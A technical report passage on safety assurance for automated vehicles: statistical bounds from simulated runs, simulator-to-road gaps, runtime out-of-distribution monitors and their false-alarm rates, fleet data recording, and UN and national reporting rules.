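MLCSHE's advantage grows as the definition becomes looser. A score of 0.20 allows the unsafe share around a pair to reach 28%, which is a generous reading of "near 10%". Under the strictest definition that produced any results, only the genetic algorithm found anything. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm is better at exploring one stretch of the boundary closely, while MLCSHE finds more separate stretches. For a monitor, which has to detect danger wherever it arises, finding more stretches is probably more useful.

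The evidence comes from one driving system, one simulator and one safety requirement in city traffic. Some of the output sequences may be ones that no real detector would produce. The number of pairs near the boundary therefore does not measure how often a car with a given detector would come close to it.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Estimating how often the car fails requires random draws from the scenario distribution. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as

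θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability density of x. In other words, θ is the total probability of all the scenarios in which the car fails.

Suppose the developer runs n independent scenarios and the car fails in none. If the true failure rate is p, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

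(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most about 5% of such test series would have no failures. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

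A failure rate of 0.1% is not low for road traffic, because a car that meets ten such crossings a day could fail once every 100 days without exceeding it. To support a rate of one in a million, the developer needs 3 million runs without a failure. At five minutes per run, as in the Pylot experiment, these would take a single machine more than 28 years. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again after every software update, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

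The rule does not apply to runs chosen by a search. A search picks each run based on the results of earlier ones rather than on how often the scenario occurs, so its share of failures does not measure the failure rate. Suppose the car fails only when someone crosses at almost 2 m/s in the heaviest permitted rain, which happens in one scenario out of 10,000. A search that finds this combination may use half its runs on it, and the share of failures is then 5,000 times the true rate. Another search may focus on scenarios in which the car only just stops, and complete 3,000 runs without a failure while missing the dangerous combination.

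Developers can still concentrate on difficult conditions if they draw at random within each group and weight the groups correctly. If 10% of crossings happen in the rain, and the car fails in 4 of 2,000 random wet scenarios and in none of 2,000 dry ones, the estimated overall failure rate is 10% of 0.2%, or 0.02%. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that dividing scenarios into groups can support an estimate of the remaining risk only if the calculation includes the probabilities within and across the groups.

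Even a correctly derived bound holds only for the simulated distribution. Suppose the car fails 1% of the time when a child runs out from behind a van. If such children make up one in 100 simulated crossings, the simulated failure rate is 0.01%, and the car has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Outside a school, where they might make up half the crossings, the failure rate would be 0.5%, five times the claimed bound. The simulation never generates the scooter rider at 5 m/s, so clean runs provide no evidence about him, however many there are.

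### Comparing simulators with each other and with the road

The bound also assumes that the simulated car fails when the real one would. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The simulator can miss real failures, which creates false confidence, or it can raise false alarms, which waste engineers' time on faults the car doesn't have.

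Some of the discrepancies come from ordinary computing problems. *Using simulation*, practical guidance by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai published by the University of York, describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that used a camera, a lidar and a neural network. The simulated lidar was too slow to run in full, so the team kept only the part that covers 15 degrees to either side of straight ahead. They justified this by showing that it made no difference to their particular test cases. But it would matter if a pedestrian were crossing, because someone standing 3 metres to the side of the cart's path would disappear from the simulated lidar once the cart came within about 11 metres.

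The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the delay accumulated. The order and timing of the calculations varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. This undermines regression testing, because if a car passes a scenario before an update and fails it afterwards, the cause may be the update or a difference in how the simulator ran. Ryan and colleagues also tried a physical test room, with the cart on rollers in front of a panel depicting a person or a car. The room was so small that they had to scale down the distances, and at these short distances the cart's vision sensors gave widely varying readings. They concluded that a good simulator may still be the better choice where a realistic test site would cost too much.

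Developers can look for a simulator's peculiarities by running the same scenario in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a procedure that groups failed tests by their characteristics and selects some from each group, leaving out duplicates. The procedure repeats each selected test several times in at least two simulators and calculates how often it fails. This can expose false alarms among the selected tests, but not false confidence, because the procedure never repeats a test that the car passed.

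*SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple simulator with a more detailed one. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving software Autoware and in 62.3% for another system, FrenetiX. But in nearly all of these scenarios, the car passed. It failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is less than a tenth of those in which it failed in at least one simulator.

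The rate of agreement can therefore be high even when the simulator misses most of the failures that occur on the track. Suppose a developer repeats 100 simulated scenarios on a test track. The car passes 90 in both settings, fails 2 in both, fails 4 only in simulation, and fails 4 only on the track. The rate of agreement is 92%, but the simulation missed four of the six failures on the track.

Few researchers publish the figures needed for such a comparison in driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Although 132 of these include a direct or matched comparison, only eight report how often the car passed or failed or how often a driver had to take over. Many more compare sensor data or vehicle paths. These measurements are useful, but the size of a difference between two images does not reliably indicate whether it will change the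 test result.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives a rate of agreement between simulated and real images, though for a different task, interpreting images of a car's interior. The study recreated 53 computer-generated scenes in a real car and compared an AI model's answers. For 89% of the features, the model was right about both images or wrong about both. This is encouraging for early testing of such models, but the scenes were still images, so the figure doesn't cover errors that arise when a car brakes on a wet road while its detector processes one image after another.

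Physical tests are also too few to carry a statistical claim on their own. Let S be a failure in simulation and R a failure on the road in the same scenario. Then

Pr(R) ≤ Pr(S) + Pr(R and not S).

After 3,000 clean simulated runs, the first term is below 0.1%. To bound the second term, the developer has to repeat randomly drawn scenarios on a track. If the car passes all 100 of 100 repeats, the rule of three gives a bound of 3%, for a total of 3.1%. The track tests alone would have given 3%, so the simulation has not improved the bound. It can do so only if the developer has other reasons to believe that false passes are rare.

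### What makes a simulation tool credible

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers submit simulated tests if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer has to document the models and their limits, verify the software, compare its results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. The manufacturer also sets a threshold for how well the results must agree, based on the intended use, and has to justify it to the approval authority. The regulation doesn't set a single threshold for every tool.

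In non-binding guidance, Ryan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers establish confidence in the quality of the simulation software, in the likeness of the simulated sensor data to real data, and in the pass or fail results. They also recommend that developers justify every change they made to the car's software to get it to run in the simulator. The golf cart shows why this matters, since the narrowed lidar and the scaled distances both meant the team tested a slightly different vehicle.

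*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, proposes that developers check whether a simulation is fit for its purpose before relying on its results. The proposal combines criteria that practitioners at different companies reported separately, so it is based on their experience rather than a trial of the complete procedure.

Whether a simulation is fit for use depends on the claim it is meant to support. Measurements of braking distance on a wet track would support simulated results about whether the car stops in time once the detector has found a pedestrian, but not results about whether the detector recognises a pedestrian through raindrops on the lens. To support those results, the developer would have to compare simulated and real camera images in the rain and, above all, the detector's output on both.

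## Tests of monitors that detect inputs outside the constraints

The bound on harm depends heavily on how many breaches of the constraints the monitors miss. Tests measure this number and how often the monitors raise false alarms.

### Conditions, training data and outputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor compares measured quantities, such as rain, speed or road type, with explicit limits, and the same kind of program can check input constraints. An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far an input is from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the component's own output is unreliable, such as unusual values inside the network, low confidence, or a pedestrian detection that disappears for one frame.

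*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, and a simple check of the car's location would rule it out. A rare sign may lie inside the ODD but appear in very few training images, so a measure of distance from the training data might flag it. The network may also have failed to learn a particular sign because the developer chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. That sign can closely resemble the training images, so only a check on the network's own behaviour is likely to help.

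The names for these monitors are not standard. Many researchers use "out-of-distribution detection" for monitors that read a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an odd internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. European aviation guidance similarly distinguishes between the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), there are established methods for monitoring the input and output but not the internal representation.

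### An experiment with runway images

Dario and colleagues compared one monitor of each kind on an aircraft task, in which a small neural network locates the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or placed it too inaccurately. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

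The ODD monitor checked six quantities that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and bank no more than 10 degrees. It had no weather data. The out-of-distribution monitor computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers recorded values from the network's last layer during correct detections and enclosed them in boxes. The monitor rejected outputs whose values fell outside the boxes.

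The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

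Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had processed them correctly. If images had been rejected at random, the network would have been wrong on about 20% of them. Two of the monitors barely improved on that rate, while the one that read the network's internal values did clearly better. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors. Error detection is a slightly unfair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits whether or not the network errs beyond them.

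In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness at three strengths. With medium defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 57.9% that the network processed correctly. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the same monitor caught errors on only 6.0%. A monitor can react strongly to one degradation and hardly at all to another that causes almost as many errors. The researchers conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

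### A test on driving data

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving recordings. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector failed in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25%). This is not the rate of dangerous situations, because a misplaced car 45 metres away also counts as a failure.

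The monitor summarises the detector's internal values from four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and outputs a failure score. A random failure frame scores higher than a random good frame 70.4% of the time (the AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 95% of the failures, the monitor raises false alarms on 75.9% of the good frames. At that setting, only about 18% of its alarms would be real, compared with 15% for alarms at random. A version that used a single frame was slightly worse, with false alarms on 81.8% of the good frames.

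The detector's own confidence could not replace the monitor because its AUROC as a warning signal was 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to be very confident about at least one of them. They recommend their monitor as a lightweight supplement to other evidence rather than as an alarm on its own.

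### From reconstruction error to an alarm

A monitor that judges every frame separately reacts to each passing oddity. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accumulate evidence instead. Their method has four parts:

1. **A strangeness score.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. An autoencoder trained on the component's own training images usually reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If z is the image and z′ its reconstruction, the score is α = ‖z − z′‖², the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.
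2. **A rank.** The developer computes the scores of calibration images, which come from the same conditions but played no part in the training. The conformal p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. If 102 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high, p = 0.05.
3. **A martingale.** This works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. For ordinary inputs, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the average factor is exactly 1. Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of ε so that nobody has to choose one.
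4. **A threshold.** *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains how to set it with Ville's inequality. If the bets are fair, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/a is at most a. For a = 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm at 1,000. Five p-values of 0.01 in a row bring the capital to 5⁵ = 3,125 and trigger it.

Cai and Koutsoukos apply this to video in two ways. In the autoencoder version, the network produces several slightly different reconstructions of each frame, and the martingale M combines their p-values. At each frame, the monitor adds log M to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The other version replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps familiar images close to a fixed point, and scores each frame by its distance from that point. Its martingale multiplies the factors for the most recent frames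 directly.

They tested both in the simulator CARLA, on a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. The training images contained rain up to level 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of 200 test episodes the rain rose above 20, which affected the images but not the road's grip. In one of these, the network's distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. With ten reconstructions per frame, the autoencoder version detected all 92 cases and raised no false alarm in the other 108. The average detection delay was 0.93 seconds, in which the car travels about 25 metres. Twenty reconstructions took 75 milliseconds to process, too long for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

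The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm settings that gave a short average delay, and rain was the only anomaly in this test. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode would still have about a one-in-three chance of raising no false alarms in 108 episodes.

### Why video strains the statistics

The guarantee in step 4 assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same inputs is equally likely. Photographs in a shuffled pile meet this assumption, but video frames don't, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If one frame shows an unusual road sign, the next almost certainly shows it too.

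As a rough example, suppose that one view in 100 contains a harmless object that gives p = 0.01 in each of five frames. If the capital starts at 1 for each view, those five frames raise it to 3,125, although the camera has recorded only one unusual object. About one view in 100 then triggers an alarm, ten times the rate of one in 1,000 that Ville's inequality would allow.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that with correlated frames the martingale can grow continuously even on familiar inputs. They therefore limit it to a short window and assume exchangeability within it. This is plausible only if the camera is so fast that successive frames differ mainly by random noise, and even then a road sign in view appears in every frame of the window. Using several reconstructions of a single frame doesn't avoid the problem either. In one ordinary episode, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed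 poorly lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. In practice, the developer has to set the threshold by experiment, so the false-alarm rate is measured on particular roads rather than guaranteed.

Two papers from October 2026 describe related difficulties. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds that when a monitor checks a forecasting model, dependence among the forecast errors can carry over to the monitor's scores, and overlapping observations can amplify it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that when a method ranks each new score among all earlier ones, scores from after a change in conditions join the comparison group and begin to look normal. A fixed calibration set avoids this, but with one such method the median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal samples, which is less than three and a half minutes of driving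 at 20 frames per second.

### Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

A monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one driving segment in 10,000 contains an anomaly, and the monitor detects 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary segments. (These figures are illustrative and much better than those from nuScenes.) A million segments then contain 100 anomalies, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 ordinary segments. The share of real alarms is

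95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Test results don't show this effect because researchers include many anomalies in their test sets. In the CARLA experiment, 46% of the episodes contained one. At that rate, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

A car can't stop at every alarm of this kind, because an unexpected stop in moving traffic is hazardous. If a segment lasts 10 seconds, the car would meet an anomaly about once in 28 hours but stop for a false alarm about every 17 minutes. An alarm this unreliable can justify a mild response, such as slowing down or leaving a larger gap to the car ahead, but a full stop needs further evidence. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 ordinary segments. By the rule of three, the developer could support that rate with about 31,500 independent ordinary segments without a false alarm, or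 nearly 90 hours of driving. Collecting that much data is feasible, but the monitor must also still detect anomalies at the stricter setting.

The same monitor is useful for choosing what to record. It would keep about 1% of all driving, including 95 of the 100 anomalies, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one. Engineers or a second program would still have to discard about 105 recordings for each useful one, but this is tolerable because they can do it after the drive. The five missed anomalies are a greater concern because they may all be of one type, which the developer would then never discover from these recordings.

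### Familiar inputs that cause failures

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would miss many failures. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The researchers mixed ordinary test images with images that were altered or came from another collection, in 27 combinations, and ran two types of network on each. They knew the origin of every image, so they could simulate a detector that never confuses the two groups. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in at least half of the experiments, because the networks also made errors on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

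The opposite mistake is rejecting a strange input that does no harm. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct outputs for every wrong one. Cai and Koutsoukos found something similar when they painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their monitor detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69.

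*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a detector had missed a person, using everyday photographs rather than driving data. Three established out-of-distribution methods had AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3%, almost the same as guessing. Apparently, these methods didn't rate the photographs with missed people as unusual. The researchers' own monitor, which compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network, reached 92.9%. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone.

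With the monitor's threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of the safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs. The gain was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The researchers concede that the comparison favours their monitor, because the established methods were trained only on photographs without missed people. The need for labelled failures is a serious restriction for a car developer, because most of the labels come from failures the developer has already found, and the monitor may not recognise a new kind. The researchers did not measure the computing time that the second network adds.

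### Combining monitors

Using several monitors that read different signals can reduce these weaknesses. If two monitors each detect 95% of anomalies and fail independently, both miss only 0.25% of them. The car can also wait to respond until both raise an alarm. With the figures from the base-rate example, this lowers the detection rate to about 90%, but it also lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, so almost half of the joint alarms are real.

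Both improvements depend on the monitors' errors being independent. If the monitors share a camera and dirt on the lens makes both miss the same 3% of anomalies, the pair misses at least 3%, however well the monitors work otherwise. False alarms can also have common causes. If harmless sights, such as a large face on an advertising poster, set off both monitors in 0.5% of ordinary segments, fewer than 2% of the joint alarms are real.

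In the runway experiment, 52% of the network's errors escaped all three monitors. If the monitors had missed errors independently, about 49% would have escaped, so common blind spots added only about three percentage points. The share was high mainly because each monitor missed around four errors in five. Adding more monitors of the same quality would catch more errors but would also reject more correct outputs.

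*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that a martingale can miss a large change in two correlated quantities. When their averages move from 0 and 0 to 20 and 10, a shift of many standard deviations, the martingale doesn't grow at all, because the score measures how well the second quantity fits the first and the shift leaves that relationship unchanged. A much smaller shift, to 2 and 2, drives the martingale above 10²⁵⁵. The undetected shift was harmless in this case because predictions of the second quantity from the first remained valid. A score based on distance from the usual averages would detect that shift, but Hallberg Szabadváry warns that the two scores together may still miss others. Running several tests separately also requires a stricter threshold for each, which makes them less sensitive to small changes.

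## What vehicles record and what fleet data can show

A monitor's alarm helps the developer only if the car still has the sensor data from the seconds before the alarm. No car can store all its sensor data. Eight cameras, each producing 20 frames per second at 2 million pixels per frame and three bytes per pixel, generate almost 1 gigabyte per second, or about 3.5 terabytes per hour. (These figures are illustrative, as are all unsourced figures below.) The car's software therefore has to choose what to save while the car is driving.

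### From trigger to review

The car first writes its data to a rolling buffer, a memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. Suppose the buffer holds 30 seconds. When a trigger fires, the car copies the last 20 seconds to permanent storage and records for another 10. Common triggers are:

- hard braking or a sudden swerve, as in the scooter case;
- an alarm from a monitor;
- disagreement between components, for example when the radar tracks an object where the camera's detector finds nothing;
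- a report from a person, such as a passenger who presses a button.

ISO 21448's own examples include emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver and events that end in a safe stop, according to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. The standard requires the developer to define the monitoring process before release.

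If a passenger takes 40 seconds to find the button, the trigger comes too late and the buffer no longer contains the event. Uploads are also limited by file size, because 30 seconds of uncompressed video from eight cameras take up 29 gigabytes. Compression reduces this greatly, but it may also remove the fine detail that caused the detector's error. A car can send a short summary first and upload the full recording only if an engineer requests it.

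People then have to review the recordings. The monitor in the base-rate example flags about 1% of all ten-second segments. In a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph, it would save about 290,000 recordings a week. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 120 people working full time, so the developer needs a second program to discard most of them first.

### What a replay needs

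To investigate an event, the developer has to reproduce it, which takes more than video.

| Content of the record | In the scooter case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Camera, lidar and radar data with exact times | Running a new detector on the same input |
| Internal outputs | Detections, predicted path, brake command | Finding the component that erred |
| Software version | The release and its settings | Reproducing the behaviour before changing it |
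| Map version | Speed limit and parking lane | Separating map errors from driving errors |
| State of each constraint | Crossing speed: broken. Rain: met. Road grip: unknown | Deciding whether the simulation's results applied |

The last row needs three possible values. If the software stored "met" whenever no monitor had raised an alarm, the record would count the road's grip as normal even though the car never measured it. An engineer who later found that the car had stopped too late would search the simulation for an error, when the cause might be a road too greasy to meet the constraints.

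### Recorders and reports that the law requires

Cars already carry event data recorders, but these typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record. Regulators want automated vehicles to have an additional recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It logs the times of certain events, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a request for the driver to take over, a collision or a severe fault. A triggering event also starts a more detailed recording.

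A DSSAD is designed largely for investigators and regulators. In Great Britain, its data could establish that the automated system was in control, which would make the company responsible for the system liable rather than the person on board. Chen and Hynd drew up a specification for the British government, weighing the information investigators need against the burden of recording it. In the scooter case, the log would record that the system was in control and braked hard. The developer would also need the camera images to rerun the detector.

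In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They come in two legal forms, one of which is a global technical regulation that the forum established on 24 June. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, according to session reports in the regulatory document database GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must give notice if it finds that it cannot.

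The other form is UN Regulation No. 185, under an older agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft takes effect six months after notification unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it was not yet in force in early October.

According to a GlobalAutoRegs report of the March session, both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. The January draft required manufacturers to fit a DSSAD and to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An annex lists the occurrences by type of report. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would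 remove "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and no system could avoid certain others. That is reasonable, but failure counts are harder to compare between companies than collision counts, because they depend on how each company judges the causes.

The United States has required crash reports since 2021. FleetOwner reported at the time that the original order gave companies 24 hours to report a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies had to send an update within ten days and report less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA has since amended the order. The original terms covered only crashes, so they would not have required a report of the scooter rider's narrow escape, although it broke an assumption behind the simulation.

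TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British proposal, comes closer to the assurance loop. It would have the manufacturer report immediately if an event invalidates the safety case, and submit other monitoring data periodically so that the regulator can look for trends. If the safety case assumed that nobody crosses faster than 2 m/s, the scooter event might well invalidate it.

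AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, recommends using fleet data to confirm the developer's initial assumptions about risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far companies do this. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a European project to develop such monitoring and calls safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational".

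### Learning how often situations occur

Triggers collect unusual events, but a developer also needs ordinary driving to estimate how often each scenario occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, outline a way to get these frequencies from customers' cars. They argue that these cars can provide a representative sample, unlike fixed roadside sensors. However, the cars have limited storage and bandwidth, and the data are personal. The cars therefore have to reduce each drive to a compact description before sending it.

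The method first describes the drive in words. At every moment, each vehicle has exactly one lateral action, such as keeping its lane, and one longitudinal action, such as braking. A program can then search the descriptions for patterns, for instance a car that cuts in and immediately slows down. The second step adds numbers by fitting a curve to each action. One option is the polynomial

P(x) = a₀x⁵ + a₁x⁴ + a₂x³ + a₃x² + a₄x + a₅,

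where x is the time and P(x) the vehicle's position along or across the lane. A lane change needs two such curves for the sideways movement, because the position is measured from the centre of the old lane before the crossing and from the new one afterwards. If the change takes 5 seconds and the car measures the position 20 times a second, 12 coefficients replace 100 measurements.

The fitted speed, integrated over time, must equal the distance the vehicle covered. Otherwise, a constant error of 0.1 m/s would misplace the vehicle by 6 metres after a minute. Software can convert the result into a standard scenario format and simulate the drive again.

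The 2024 paper is a project outline that illustrates the method on one recorded stretch of driving. It leaves data collection and upload outside the project and treats the last step, deriving the joint distribution of all the parameters, as an open research question. It therefore provides no frequencies that a developer could use. The method also starts from signals that the car's computers have already processed, so the resulting description would omit a pedestrian whom the sensors missed and could not be used to rerun a camera detector.

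The joint distribution matters because hazards tend to coincide. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a child crosses in one driving segment in 1,000 and low sun dazzles the camera in one in 100. If these events were independent, they would coincide in one segment in 100,000. But if school ends when the winter sun is low, and the sun dazzles the camera during a tenth of the crossings, they coincide in one in 10,000.

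### Failures that leave no record

Recorded events are a biased sample of what happens on the road because some kinds of failure are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose a fleet's cars brake too late 100 times and fail to detect a pedestrian 100 times. Late braking usually ends in hard braking, so the cars record 90 of those events. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian drives on normally, and another sensor triggers a recording in only five cases. From the recordings alone, the developer would think late braking was 18 times as common as missed pedestrians.

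If the developer knew that the cars record 90% of one kind of failure and 5% of the other, dividing each recorded count by its share would recover the true numbers. This doesn't work for a failure that no trigger ever catches, because its recorded count is always zero.

Comparing two triggers that work differently can give a rough estimate of how many events neither recorded. Suppose a monitor flags 60 missed pedestrians, the radar flags 40, and 20 of these are the same events. The monitor caught half of the radar's cases. If the two are independent, it presumably caught half of all cases, so there were about 120. The cars recorded 80 different events, so both triggers missed about 40. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is too low if the triggers tend to catch the same events, for example because both work better when the pedestrian stands clear of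 other objects.

The developer can also save clips at random, whether or not a trigger fires, and pay people to look for errors in them. This finds common failures that no trigger catches, but it works poorly for rare ones. If reviewers find no missed pedestrian in 3,000 random ten-second clips, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one miss per 1,000 clips, or one every 2.8 hours of driving.

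### When there are too many rare hazards to fix

Even perfect recording might not make a fleet much safer if the remaining risk has a heavy tail, meaning that it consists of a vast number of different hazards, each very rare. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, raise this problem with the approach in ISO 21448, in which developers find hazardous scenarios and deal with them one by one. With a heavy tail, finding enough of the hazards may cost more than any developer can afford.

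Suppose a developer simulates 10 billion miles, bases the simulation on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks it with 10 million miles of road tests. A type of event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of being absent from the recorded data. There may be many such types, which together can happen far more often than once in 100 million miles.

The table compares three fleets that each have one hazardous event per 100,000 miles. Each fleet drives 100 million miles and records all of its roughly 1,000 events. The developer then eliminates every type of hazard that occurred at least once.

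| Types of hazard | Rate of each type | Types found | Rate of events after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per million miles | 10 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 1 per 100 million miles | 632 | 1 per 272,000 miles |
| 100,000 | 1 per 10 billion miles | 995 | 1 per 101,000 miles |

In the last row, the developer has fixed 995 faults and lowered the risk by 1%, so a long list of fixed faults is poor evidence of safety. Similarly, Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the standard's division into known and unknown scenarios is based on the number of scenarios rather than their risk.

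Engineers can use the recordings to estimate what share of future events will be of a type nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. In the middle row, about 368 of the 1,000 events are the only one of their type, so the estimate is 37%. In the last row, it is 99%. But the estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events into types, and it ignores events that the cars don't record.

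Koopman and Wagner have no data showing that road hazards follow such a distribution, and they put the argument conditionally. The table also assumes that each fix removes a single type of hazard, but a rule that slows the car beside parked vans helps with scooters, dogs and running children, including cases that nobody has recorded. The argument is strongest where every rare event needs its own fix, as may happen when a developer retrains a detector on one odd-looking object at a time.

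They propose deploying on a small scale while much is still uncertain. At one hazardous event per 100,000 miles, 100 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year would have 40 such events a year, whereas 10,000 cars would have 4,000. But a small fleet collects data more slowly, and the 100 cars would need 25 years to drive 100 million miles.

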